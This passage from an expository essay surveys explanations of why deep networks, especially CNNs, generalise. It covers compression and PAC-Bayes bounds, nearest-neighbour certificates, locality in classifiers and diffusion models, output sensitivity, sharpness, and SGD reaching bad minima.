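$$\sqrt{\frac{2{,}107 + 16 + 3}{120{,}000}} \approx 0.133.$$

The true error is therefore at most 13.3 percentage points above the training error. The published bound is lower, at 11.6% including training error, because it is derived from a tighter inequality.

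The same formula shows how much compression a useful bound requires. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, the last term reaches 100 points at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. Zhang and colleagues' small Inception takes up 6.6 megabytes when stored as 32-bit numbers. A network that has memorised random labels can never be compressed enough, because each of ten equally likely labels carries about 3.3 bits, so reproducing 50,000 of them takes about 166,000 bits on average. Lotfi and colleagues prove that a model cannot both be compressible and fit random labels.

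Wenda Zhou and colleagues applied compression bounds to ImageNet in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2019). They removed many weights from a trained network and stored the rest at low precision. Lotfi and colleagues later made the network compressible during training. They wrote its weights as $\theta = \theta_0 + Aw$, where the starting weights $\theta_0$ and the random matrix $A$ are fixed before training, so the description only has to specify the much shorter vector $w$. They rounded the entries of $w$ to a few learned values and gave the most common values the shortest codes. A harder task needs a longer $w$, and therefore a longer description.

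| Upper bound on the error | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenda Zhou and colleagues | 46% | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | 11.6% | 58.2% | 94.6% | 93.5% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, after pretraining on other images | 9.0% | 35.1% | 81.3% | – |
| Random guessing (actual error) | 90% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

A bound below 100% can still be a weak guarantee. The ImageNet figures show only that the compressed networks do better than guessing.

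### What compression shows about convolution

Lotfi and colleagues also used their bounds to compare a CNN with a fully connected network, each with 500,000 parameters and trained on CIFAR-10. The CNN fitted the images with a shorter description and so had the better bound. They then shuffled the pixels, which destroys the arrangement that small filters rely on. This did not affect the fully connected network, but it made the CNN much less compressible, and the CNN's bound became the worse of the two. With shuffled labels, every bound for both networks was 100%.

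Rotation showed a similar pattern. A network equivariant under eight rotations was more compressible than an ordinary one when the data had the same symmetry, as in a version of MNIST with rotated digits. Training on random batches made little difference to the bound. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had a bound of 74.7% with SGD and 75.3% with gradients computed on the whole training set.

The shuffled-pixel result explains the most of these, because convolution loses its advantage even though the architecture, parameter count and training algorithm stay the same. The advantage must therefore come from a match between the architecture and the arrangement of pixels in real images. But the length of the description is known only after training, so the account replaces the question of why CNNs generalise with the question of why training them on photographs leads to short descriptions. Lotfi and colleagues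 also acknowledge that their bounds favour smaller models, although larger ones tend to generalise better.

In *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning*, Beck and Ochs (2025) derive PAC-Bayes bounds for models that share a symmetry with their data, including symmetries such as translation, where the set of possible shifts is unbounded. To their knowledge, these are the first PAC-Bayes bounds that explain the success of CNNs. The argument treats a CNN as exactly translation invariant, but real CNNs usually are not, because of padding and strides.

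### Certifying a network through its last hidden layer

The prior in a PAC-Bayes bound must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, but it may depend on other data. Researchers can therefore train a network on part of the training set, centre the prior on the trained network and compute the bound on the rest. This lowers Lotfi and colleagues' error bound from 58.2% to 16.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 93.5% to 40.9% on ImageNet. They argue that such bounds explain almost nothing, because nearly all the learning takes place while constructing the prior, which the bound does not constrain, and the rest of the calculation amounts to measuring error on a validation set.

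Recent bounds for unmodified networks also rely on held-out data. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) trained a second model whose error is easier to bound, then added the rate at which the two models disagree to that bound. This gave an error bound of 17.4% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) lowered the bound to 13.0% without training a separate kind of model. They took the numbers in the network's last hidden layer as each image's features and classified the image by a vote among the training images with the nearest features.

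They divide the training set into five parts, or folds, and train a network on four of them. The bound adds three rates, each with an allowance for sampling error:

- **Nearest-neighbour error:** how often the vote gives the wrong label on the held-out fold.
- **Disagreement:** how often the vote and the four-fold network give different labels on the held-out fold.
- **Instability:** how often the four-fold network and the final network, trained on all the data, give different labels on separate unlabelled images.

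The sum is a valid bound because the final network can be wrong only if the vote is wrong or at least one of the two networks disagrees with it. The proof does not use any measure of the weights.

| Network | Data | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 44.6% | 95.5% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 21.2% | 51.1% |
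| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 19.4% | 44.6% |

The gap between bound and test error on CIFAR-10 is about 8 points for both convolutional networks. Göring and colleagues know of no earlier informative bound on CIFAR-100 for an unmodified network, and Lotfi and colleagues' bound of 94.6% was for a compressed one. The largest term in Göring and colleagues' bound is the nearest-neighbour error. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they report a nearest-neighbour error of 5.7%, disagreement of 1.8% and instability of 1.2%. These add up to less than the bound of 12.4%, so they presumably exclude the allowance for sampling error.

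Separating the terms helps show where a network fails. As networks get wider, test error sometimes rises and then falls again near the width at which they can just fit their training data, a pattern called double descent. Göring and colleagues widened a ResNet-18 in steps and found that the nearest-neighbour error fell steadily while the disagreement peaked, so the problem was in the final linear layer, which was not yet using the features well. They found a related weakness when they added noise to the weights of a trained ResNet-18. Its accuracy fell to 67%, but voting on its features was still right 84% of the time. That may be one reason PAC-Bayes bounds, which add noise to every layer, are often loose.

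### From certificate to explanation

Göring and colleagues go further and argue that good class geometry, in which images of one class lie close together, causes generalisation. To test this, they trained six-layer fully connected networks on photographs of house numbers, with a penalty that pushed the features of same-class images apart in every hidden layer but did not constrain the network's answers. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing. The nearest-neighbour classifier also got worse. The pattern held for four activation functions, though the timing differed.

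The experiment shows that a network can keep its memorised answers but lose its ability to generalise when training damages its features. It is weaker evidence about what causes good generalisation in ordinary training. The penalty acted on every hidden layer and may have changed more than class geometry. The nearest-neighbour error is also measured on new images, so we would expect it to rise with the network's test error. The networks had no convolutions, so the experiment cannot show why convolution helps.

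Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound for the ResNet-18 with a test error of 4.7%. Applied to its 10,000 labelled test images, the inequality bounds the network's true error at 5.9% with 95% confidence. This is much tighter than Göring and colleagues' 13.0%, but it doesn't explain why the network is accurate, since the same calculation would be valid for any architecture and training method. Göring and colleagues' bound needs no labels beyond the training set and indicates which part of the network is at fault, but most of its tightness also comes from held-out images. The bound is 13% for a ResNet and 95.5% for a fully connected network because the ResNet's features work better on those images. The bound doesn't explain why they work better, and Göring and colleagues leave open how SGD builds such features.

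### What would count as an explanation

Dziugaite and Roy hold that an explanation must include an informative bound, because a vacuous one does not prove that the network generalises at all. This is a reasonable minimum, but the Hoeffding calculation meets it too. Lotfi and colleagues also want the bound to account for the whole of learning and to change when someone breaks the structure of the data. They consider compression alone sufficient to explain many properties of generalisation.

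In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues propose a "learning mechanics" modelled on physics. It would describe how training proceeds and predict average outcomes accurately instead of proving worst-case bounds. They expect the theory to start from first principles and make quantitative claims that experiments can refute. They think the compression view is probably right but does not yet explain how architecture and training produce the compression.

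Their best practical example concerns the learning rate, the step size of training. In the usual set-up, the best learning rate changes with the width of the network. A scaling of the starting weights and step sizes derived from theory keeps it nearly constant, so engineers can tune a small model and reuse the setting on a large one. They also cite work that predicts the behaviour of image-generating diffusion models from an assumed bias towards locality. They note that CNNs and transformers perform about equally well when compute, data and training recipe match, and take this as a sign that the two have similar inductive biases. If so, a theory of generalisation cannot be based on convolution alone.

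*Quick Paper Review*, a critical response on the forum LessWrong, finds the case that some theory of this kind will emerge stronger than the case that it will be broad or useful, but is convinced by neither. It objects that the research has mostly explained known experimental results, and that engineers can find the learning-rate rules by trial or from toy models. It also complains that learning mechanics does not try to recover the algorithm that a particular network has learned. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher in the field, is more hopeful and proposes a demanding test. A good theory should predict in advance the measurable rate at which test error falls with more data or larger models. In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, Boaz Barak strongly suspects that no full theory of deep learning exists.

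Some of the disagreement is about how much the data explains. One commenter on the review argues that the missing part must be a theory of data, because theories of the learning process have had so much trouble with the largest models. The reviewer replies that data can't be the whole answer, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of it. Lotfi and colleagues' comparison of a CNN with a fully connected network supports both points, because either shuffling the pixels or removing the convolutions is enough to eliminate the CNN's advantage.

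## Local sensitivity as an explanation

Shuffling the pixels of every image removes a CNN's advantage, so the advantage must depend on how neighbouring pixels relate to each other. A common informal explanation is that CNNs have "local sensitivity", but people use this phrase for two different claims. The first is that locality suits images, because each unit takes input from only a small patch and nearby pixels usually belong to the same edge, texture or object. The second is that training finds a function with low sensitivity, meaning that its output changes little when its input changes slightly.

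Neither locality nor low sensitivity implies the other. A unit that multiplies a single pixel by a million is local but extremely sensitive. The mean brightness of a 32 by 32 grey image depends on all 1,024 pixels, but changing one pixel by 1 changes the mean by less than 0.001.

### How much accuracy comes from locality

Neyshabur compared full, local and shared connections in two layouts, each with two fully connected layers. The deep layout also has eight convolutional layers, and the shallow one has a single convolutional layer with 9 by 9 filters. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after 4,000 passes through the data, ten times as many as in the results quoted earlier. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

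| Layout and data | Fully connected | Locally connected | Convolutional | Gain from locality | Further gain from weight sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, CIFAR-10 | 63.62 | 86.07 | 89.79 | 22.45 | 3.72 |
| Deep, CIFAR-100 | 35.51 | 55.71 | 62.26 | 20.20 | 6.55 |
| Deep, SVHN | 90.97 | 95.85 | 95.86 | 4.88 | 0.01 |
| Shallow, CIFAR-10 | 78.63 | 85.86 | 87.05 | 7.23 | 1.19 |
| Shallow, CIFAR-100 | 51.43 | 62.03 | 62.51 | 10.60 | 0.48 |
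| Shallow, SVHN | 91.80 | 93.98 | 93.38 | 2.18 | −0.60 |

Locality accounts for most of the gain in all six rows. The deep rows probably exaggerate its effect, because the deep fully connected network does worse than the shallow one even though both have 256 million parameters. Some of the 22-point gain on CIFAR-10 therefore reflects how poorly deep fully connected networks train. The shallow rows are a fairer test. The shallow locally connected network has 147 million parameters, more than half as many as the fully connected one, and still gains 7 points on CIFAR-10, so its smaller parameter count is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

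The split between the two gains also depends on removing weight sharing before locality. Neyshabur did not test a network that shares its weights but has filters as large as the image, so we can't tell from the table how much weight sharing would contribute without locality. Neyshabur also trained ResNet-18, which shares weights, with filters between 3 and 15 pixels wide. A training method that pushes weights to zero beat ordinary SGD at every width, and by the most with wide filters. Limiting what a filter depends on therefore seems to help networks that already share weights.

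### Classifying images from small patches

How much of an image does a classifier need to consider at once? Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built classifiers that never combine information from distant parts of the image until the last step. They took ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which do not enlarge the receptive field. Each unit in the top convolutional layer then depends on a patch of only $q$ by $q$ pixels. The network, called BagNet-$q$, turns each patch $x_p$ into a list of 2,048 features $\phi(x_p)$, scores every class from that list and averages the scores over all $N$ patches:

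$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_c \cdot \phi(x_p).$$

The average does not depend on the order of the patches, so a BagNet has no information about how the parts of an object fit together. An image of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a complete bicycle.

BagNets still perform well on ImageNet, where the images are 224 by 224 pixels. With 17 by 17 patches, each covering 0.6% of the image, their five best guesses include the right label 80.5% of the time, roughly the level of AlexNet. With 33 by 33 patches, each covering about 2%, this rises to 87.6%. The best classifiers of this kind before deep learning, which used hand-designed features, reached about 75%. The patches that count most are sometimes surprising. BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the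 camera.

Brendel and Bethge then asked whether ordinary CNNs work in a similar way. They scrambled images with an algorithm that keeps local textures but destroys the overall shape. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find the scrambled images much harder. They also blanked out patches one at a time and then all together. If a network simply adds up local evidence, the separate effects should sum to the joint effect. This was nearly true for VGG-16 when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, but less so for deeper and more accurate networks. Masking the 100 small patches that mattered most to BagNet-33, about 13% of the image, lowered the average probability for the leading class to 0.19 in VGG-16 and 0.39 in ResNet-152. The more accurate networks therefore combine information over larger distances.

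These results show that small patches contain enough information to classify most ImageNet photographs, but not that a small receptive field improves generalisation. Accuracy rises as the patches grow, and the most accurate networks are the least like BagNets. Neyshabur's experiments support small filters within each layer, which a deep network can still combine into a view of the whole image. Brendel and Bethge suspect that CNNs fail on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as cartoons, because they rely on local texture. If so, locality helps on new photographs from the same source but may hurt on other kinds of image.

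### Learning local filters from data

If locality suits images, a network without built-in locality might learn it. When Neyshabur trained the shallow fully connected network with ordinary SGD, it did so only partly. Its first-layer filters had similar values at neighbouring pixels but still covered the whole image. Neyshabur then used β-LASSO, which at each step adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and then sets weights below a threshold to zero. The filters became small and local, and they sampled scattered pixels within a neighbourhood instead of every pixel. The first layer ended with fewer non-zero weights than the locally connected network, and only slightly more than the CNN.

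Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 78.63% to 85.19%, close to the locally connected network's 85.86%. On SVHN it reached 94.07%, slightly above both the locally connected and the convolutional network. β-LASSO contains no information about where pixels are, and shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change its results. The local pattern must therefore come from the images. The preference for few connections comes from the training method, and the network did considerably worse without that preference.

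According to Mori and Weber's *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026), Ingrosso and Goldt showed in 2022 that localised filters can emerge in fully connected networks because the inputs have non-Gaussian statistics. Averages and pairwise correlations completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so the cause Ingrosso and Goldt identified lies in structure that pairwise correlations do not capture. Their result and Neyshabur's both suggest that a network with built-in locality does not have to discover a pattern that is already in the data. Theorems about simplified problems confirm that this can reduce the number of examples needed.

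### Locality in image generators

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, allow a more exact test. Training takes an image $x_0$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha$ ranges from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise). The network learns to predict $x_0$ from $x_t$ with the smallest possible squared error. For a training set $x^1,\dots,x^N$, the best possible prediction has an exact formula:

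$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\,x^i, \qquad w_i(x) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-\sqrt{\alpha}\,x^i\|^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

This is an average of the training images, with more weight on those closer to the noisy input. As the noise shrinks, the weight shifts entirely to the closest image. A model that met its training objective perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training images. Real diffusion models produce new ones, so something must keep them from reaching the perfect solution, in a useful way.

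*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) proposes that locality and translation equivariance make these models generalise. It derives the best possible denoiser under each restriction. Under locality, the denoiser weights the training images separately for each pixel, based only on how well the patch around that pixel matches the patch at the same place in each image. Adding equivariance also allows matches with patches from other places.

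As a toy example, suppose there are two training images, AB and CD, each made of two non-overlapping patches.

- The unrestricted denoiser can only produce AB or CD.
- With equivariance alone, it can also produce the shifted images BA and DC.
- With locality alone, it can produce AB, CD, AD and CB.
- With both, any of the four patches can appear in either place, which gives 16 images.

Real patches overlap, so neighbouring patches must match where they overlap, but the number of possible images still grows exponentially with the number of patches. Kamb and Ganguli call these images patch mosaics.

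They compared these formulas with trained convolutional networks, giving both the same starting noise. They measured agreement with $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and can be negative for a very bad one. For the best architecture on each of four datasets, the median $r^2$ was between 0.94 and 0.96. The theory also reproduces a well-known flaw of diffusion models, which often draw the wrong number of limbs. If distant patches can't influence each other late in the process, nothing ensures that the total number of limbs is right. For networks with self-attention, which connects every part of an image to every other part, the median $r^2$ on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0.77.

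The theory doesn't predict patch size, so Kamb and Ganguli choose, for each noise level, the size that best matches the trained network. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, by Niedoba and colleagues, presents a similar theory without equivariance and also reproduces network behaviour by combining local denoisers. They note in their lay summary that models with different designs tend to produce similar images when trained on the same data, which is hard to explain if the architecture alone is responsible.

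### Data statistics as the source of locality

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attribute the locality to the training images instead. They note that transformers, which have no built-in restriction to patches, also generate new images, and that the receptive field of a U-Net, the usual convolutional architecture for diffusion, generally covers the whole image. A U-Net could therefore use distant pixels if they were useful.

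For each output pixel, they measure a sensitivity field, which is the derivative of that pixel with respect to every input pixel. Locality then means that the derivative is close to zero outside a small neighbourhood, so here the two senses of local sensitivity meet. To predict the field from the data, they considered the best denoiser that is a linear function of its input, known as the Wiener filter. Leaving aside a scale factor, its matrix of sensitivities is

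$$W = U\,\mathrm{diag}\left(\frac{\lambda_i^2}{\lambda_i^2+\sigma^2}\right)U^T.$$

The columns of $U$ are the principal components of the training images, the patterns along which the images vary independently. The variance along component $i$ is $\lambda_i^2$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The filter keeps components in which the images vary much more than the noise and suppresses the rest.

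A two-pixel example shows why correlation determines the field. In this example, each pixel has variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. The two components are their normalised sum and difference, with variances $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$. If $\rho = 0.9$ and the noise variance is 1, the filter estimates the first pixel as 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. If $\rho = 0$ with the same noise, the weights are 0.5 and 0, because the neighbour contains no useful information. If $\rho = 0.9$ but the noise variance is only 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. In photographs, correlation falls with distance, so the filter depends mostly on nearby pixels, and its field shrinks as the noise decreases.

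Lukoianov and colleagues tested this account in three ways. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a transformer learned similar sensitivity fields, and both resembled the Wiener filter's. On CelebA-HQ, a collection of centred faces, a U-Net's fields were not local and differed from pixel to pixel. Near an eye, for example, they reflected correlations between the two eyes. Finally, Lukoianov and colleagues added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, always in the same place but in a random colour, which made the W's pixels correlated with each other. A U-Net trained on these images developed a sensitivity field in the shape of a W.

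They also replaced Kamb and Ganguli's square patches with patches derived from the Wiener filter and compared how well each formula predicts a U-Net's output.

| Prediction | $r^2$, CIFAR-10 | $r^2$, CelebA-HQ | $r^2$, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Niedoba and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
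| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Same U-Net design, different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Kamb and Ganguli's theory scores much lower here than in their own paper, but the networks were different, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. A simple linear filter does better than their theory on all three datasets here. Allowing patches to match at other positions did not improve the new formula, which counts against equivariance being necessary. But a second U-Net with a different random start predicts the first one far better than any formula does, so correlations between pixels leave much of the behaviour unexplained.

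The experiment with the letter W is strong evidence that a U-Net's architecture does not force its sensitivity to be local, but weaker evidence that architecture is irrelevant to generalisation. The training data alone lead to the unrestricted denoiser, which only memorises. Lukoianov and colleagues get a different answer by assuming that the denoiser is linear, or at least that its sensitivity field is the same for every image. The data then determine the shape of the field, but something else must explain why trained networks behave almost linearly instead of memorising. Their revised abstract leaves a role for architecture, since it describes the network's main function as capturing locality patterns already in the data.

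Other work suggests that locality has limits as an explanation. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* argues that local denoisers necessarily fail during a narrow stage between the early and late phases of denoising, and locates this stage in experiments on MNIST. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends Kamb and Ganguli's approach to models of discrete symbols. For models that learn to fill in masked symbols, locality and equivariance were not enough to characterise generalisation, so the theory needed further assumptions about architecture and optimisation. None of these results transfers automatically to classifiers, which output a label rather than an image.

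### Measuring how much the output changes

Low sensitivity needs a numerical definition. Let $f(x)$ be the list of class probabilities that a network assigns to an image $x$. The input-output Jacobian $J$ is the table of derivatives $J_{ij} = \partial f_i/\partial x_j$, which gives the rate at which the probability of class $i$ changes with input number $j$. The usual summary is its Frobenius norm,

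$$\|J\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2}.$$

If independent Gaussian noise $\Delta$ with a small variance $v$ disturbs every input, the expected squared change in the output is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\Delta)-f(x)\|^2 \approx \mathbb{E}\,\|J\Delta\|^2 = v\,\|J\|_F^2.$$

The Jacobian norm therefore measures sensitivity to random noise. Calculating it doesn't require the image's label.

*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) measured this norm in thousands of networks that varied in width, depth, activation function and training method. Its main analysis of CIFAR-10 covers 2,160 networks that fitted every training label. Networks with a smaller norm on the test images tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, and the same held on the other datasets. True labels, data augmentation, ReLU units and training on small batches each lowered both the norm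 and the gap in paired comparisons that changed one factor at a time. Sensitivity was lower near training images than in random parts of the input space.

Unlike the VC dimension, the Jacobian norm differs between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels, so the random-label experiment does not rule it out as an explanation. But the networks in the study were all fully connected. The results show that sensitivity varies with generalisation among such networks, not whether sensitivity accounts for the advantage of convolution.

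*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran, 2020) compares CNNs with fully connected networks. Forouzesh et al. added noise to the input and measured the variance of the change in the network's output, averaged over the classes. They used the output before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. On part of CIFAR-10, a small CNN had much lower sensitivity and a lower test loss than a fully connected network, with about 450,000 parameters in each. Some CNNs with more parameters than the fully connected networks also had lower sensitivity and test loss.

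Forouzesh and colleagues explain the link between sensitivity and test loss through variance, the part of the loss that comes from differences between training runs. Under strong assumptions about the distribution of the weights, input noise and random variation in the weights pass through the layers in a similar way, so a network that amplifies one also amplifies the other. They call the resulting formula crude, but it matches many of their experiments.

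The CNN may be less sensitive than the fully connected network partly because of its starting weights. Both networks started from weights with variance 1, however many inputs a unit had. With such weights, a unit's response to noise grows with its number of inputs, and a convolutional unit has few. If the filters were 3 by 3, which fits the stated parameter count, the CNN was already about five times less sensitive before training began. Standard initialisation methods scale the weights to remove such differences.

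### Tests of the low-sensitivity explanation

The strength of the correlation depends heavily on the measure. Across a wide range of CNNs, Forouzesh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the logarithms of sensitivity and test loss. For trained VGG and ResNet networks with test accuracies of up to 87%, the figures were lower:

| Measure | Correlation with test loss |
|---|---|
| Response to noise, before softmax | 0.648 |
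| Jacobian norm, before softmax | 0.414 |
| Response to noise, after softmax | 0.381 |
| Jacobian norm, after softmax | 0.116 |

The last row is the measure that Novak and colleagues used, and it fails for confident mistakes. With two classes, the derivative of the correct class's probability $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$, but only 0.0099 when $p$ is 0.99 or 0.01. A network that is confidently wrong is therefore as insensitive as one that is confidently right. Novak and colleagues found that the norm for some misclassified images was many orders of magnitude smaller than for correctly classified ones.

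Measuring sensitivity before the softmax avoids this problem but makes the result depend on the scale of the network's scores. Dividing all the scores by 10 doesn't change which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same, but sensitivity falls by a factor of 100. Weight norms have a similar defect.

Even a strong correlation would not show that low sensitivity causes good generalisation, as Forouzesh and colleagues acknowledge. For example, training on random labels raises both sensitivity and test error, so the two would rise together even if neither affected the other. Sensitivity rises because the network has to separate similar images with different labels, so its output must change steeply between them. Test error rises because the network can learn nothing from random labels that applies to new images. A better test would change sensitivity directly, such as by penalising the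 Jacobian norm, while keeping the architecture, data and labels the same.

Low sensitivity is also easy to achieve without learning. A function that gives the same probabilities for every image has a Jacobian of zero. Like random guessing, it has high error but a generalisation gap near zero, so it would look ideal in a plot of sensitivity against the gap. Novak and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a nearly perfect fit to the training data in their main comparisons. The explanation is then that the network fits the data with a function that changes slowly. This does not explain why training finds such a function, or why it would do so more often in a CNN.

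Adversarial examples are images altered too slightly for people to notice, in a way chosen to make a network misclassify them. They show that networks which generalise well can still be very sensitive in some directions. Novak and colleagues point out that several methods of producing them search along directions of high sensitivity, whereas the Frobenius norm describes the average over all directions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If a network responds to changes in only one direction, a random disturbance typically has about 1/55 of the effect of an equally large disturbance in that direction, since $\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 55$. A network can therefore tolerate random noise but fail under a deliberate attack. Adversarial examples thus refute the claim that a good classifier's output barely changes under any slight change of input, but not the weaker claim about typical changes.

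Pixel noise is also a poor model of how one photograph differs from another. Shifting a 32 by 32 image of alternating black (0) and white (1) columns by one column reverses every pixel, which moves the image a distance of $\sqrt{1{,}024} = 32$. A uniform grey image with the value 0.5 is only 16 from the original. A network could be insensitive to small noise around the striped image and still give the shifted version a different label. Forouzesh and colleagues concede that their noise may be unrealistic and would prefer to vary the factors that generate an image. Translations and smooth warps are such changes, and a small Jacobian norm does not guarantee that a network tolerates them.

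## Local search as an explanation

Low sensitivity describes the function that training finds, but not why training finds it. A common informal answer is that gradient descent is a local search. It starts from random weights and moves in small steps, so it explores only a tiny part of weight space. In outline, the argument is:

1. Many weight settings fit the training data perfectly.
2. Some of these settings generalise badly.
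3. Gradient descent reaches only settings near its starting point or in flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss.
4. The settings it reaches generalise well.

Some versions of the local search explanation also credit the noise from SGD's random batches, which supposedly knocks the weights out of narrow basins. The LessWrong post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* describes settling in flat basins as the standard explanation on that site, but objects that generalisation "is not just a question of broad basins".

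### Sharpness and the edge of stability

The Hessian of the training loss is the matrix of its second derivatives, $H_{ij} = \partial^2 L/\partial w_i \partial w_j$. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is called the sharpness and is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. A minimum is flat if its sharpness is low.

There are two common reasons to expect flat minima to generalise. If the loss on new data has the same shape as the training loss but is slightly displaced, the displacement raises the loss at the trained weights a little in a flat minimum and a lot in a sharp one. Weights in a flat region can also be rounded with little effect on the loss, so they take fewer bits to describe, which connects flatness to the PAC-Bayes and compression bounds.

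The step size $\eta$ limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle in. Take a loss with a single weight, $L = \frac12 \lambda w^2$. Its gradient is $\lambda w$, so each step gives

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w.$$

The weight converges to the minimum only if $|1-\eta\lambda| < 1$, which requires the curvature $\lambda$ to be below $2/\eta$. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, the threshold is 20. At a curvature of 15, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5, so the weight converges. At a curvature of 25, each step multiplies it by −1.5, so it jumps across the minimum and lands further away each time.

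In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed that when networks are trained with full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness typically rises to about this threshold, $2/\eta$, and then hovers there. They named this regime the edge of stability. The loss sometimes jumps but keeps falling over longer periods. Gradient descent therefore avoids very sharp minima, but it typically ends up at a point about as sharp as the step size allows, not at the flattest minima.

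### The same function at different sharpness

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that flatness, as usually defined, does not by itself imply good generalisation. Rescaling the weights on either side of a ReLU unit changes the sharpness and PAC-Bayes bounds but not the network's function.

Gradient descent can settle at one minimum but not at another that computes the same function, because the two differ in sharpness. Let $f(x) = w_2 \max(0, w_1 x)$ be a network with one hidden unit, trained on a single example, $x = 1$, with target 1. With the loss $\frac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$, every positive pair $(w_1, w_2)$ with $w_1w_2 = 1$ is a minimum, and its sharpness is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. The pair (1, 1) has sharpness 2 and the pair (10, 0.1) has sharpness 100.01, although both give the same output for every input. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent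 can settle at the first pair but not at the second.

Dinh and colleagues prove that this rescaling can make nearly any minimum of a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp, and it also works for convolutional layers. Measuring flatness by volume does not help, because every minimum they consider lies in a connected region of almost constant loss that has infinite volume, so all of them count as equally flat.

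Dinh and colleagues accept that the minima that generalise well in experiments tend to be flatter, but argue that any definition of flatness has to specify how the weights represent the function. In the one-unit example, rescaling cannot reduce the sharpness $w_1^2+w_2^2$ below $2w_1w_2 = 2$, so an upper limit on sharpness can still restrict the function itself. Dinh and colleagues show that this lower bound disappears in networks that normalise their weights, where the same function can be arbitrarily flat or arbitrarily sharp.

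More recent experiments also show that models can generalise without being flat. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks in which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly.

### Bad solutions within reach

SGD can also reach solutions that generalise badly. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) made several copies of each training image, blanked out random pixels and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network to fit these labels, then used its weights as the starting point for ordinary training on the true labels.

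On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with plain SGD reached a test accuracy of 84.8% from random weights but only 56.0% from the bad starting point, although both networks fitted every true training label. On CIFAR-100, some networks lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy.

The distances between these weight settings count against the idea that solutions near the start are good ones. Liu and colleagues divided each distance by the length of the final weight vector. The good solution was 0.95 from the random start, and the bad solution was 0.88. SGD moved only 0.21 from the bad starting point to reach the bad solution, so it changed the weights just enough to fit the labels. A bad solution can be as close to an ordinary random start as a good one, and which one SGD finds depends on the path it takes.

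Standard additions to SGD removed most of the damage:

| Training method | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

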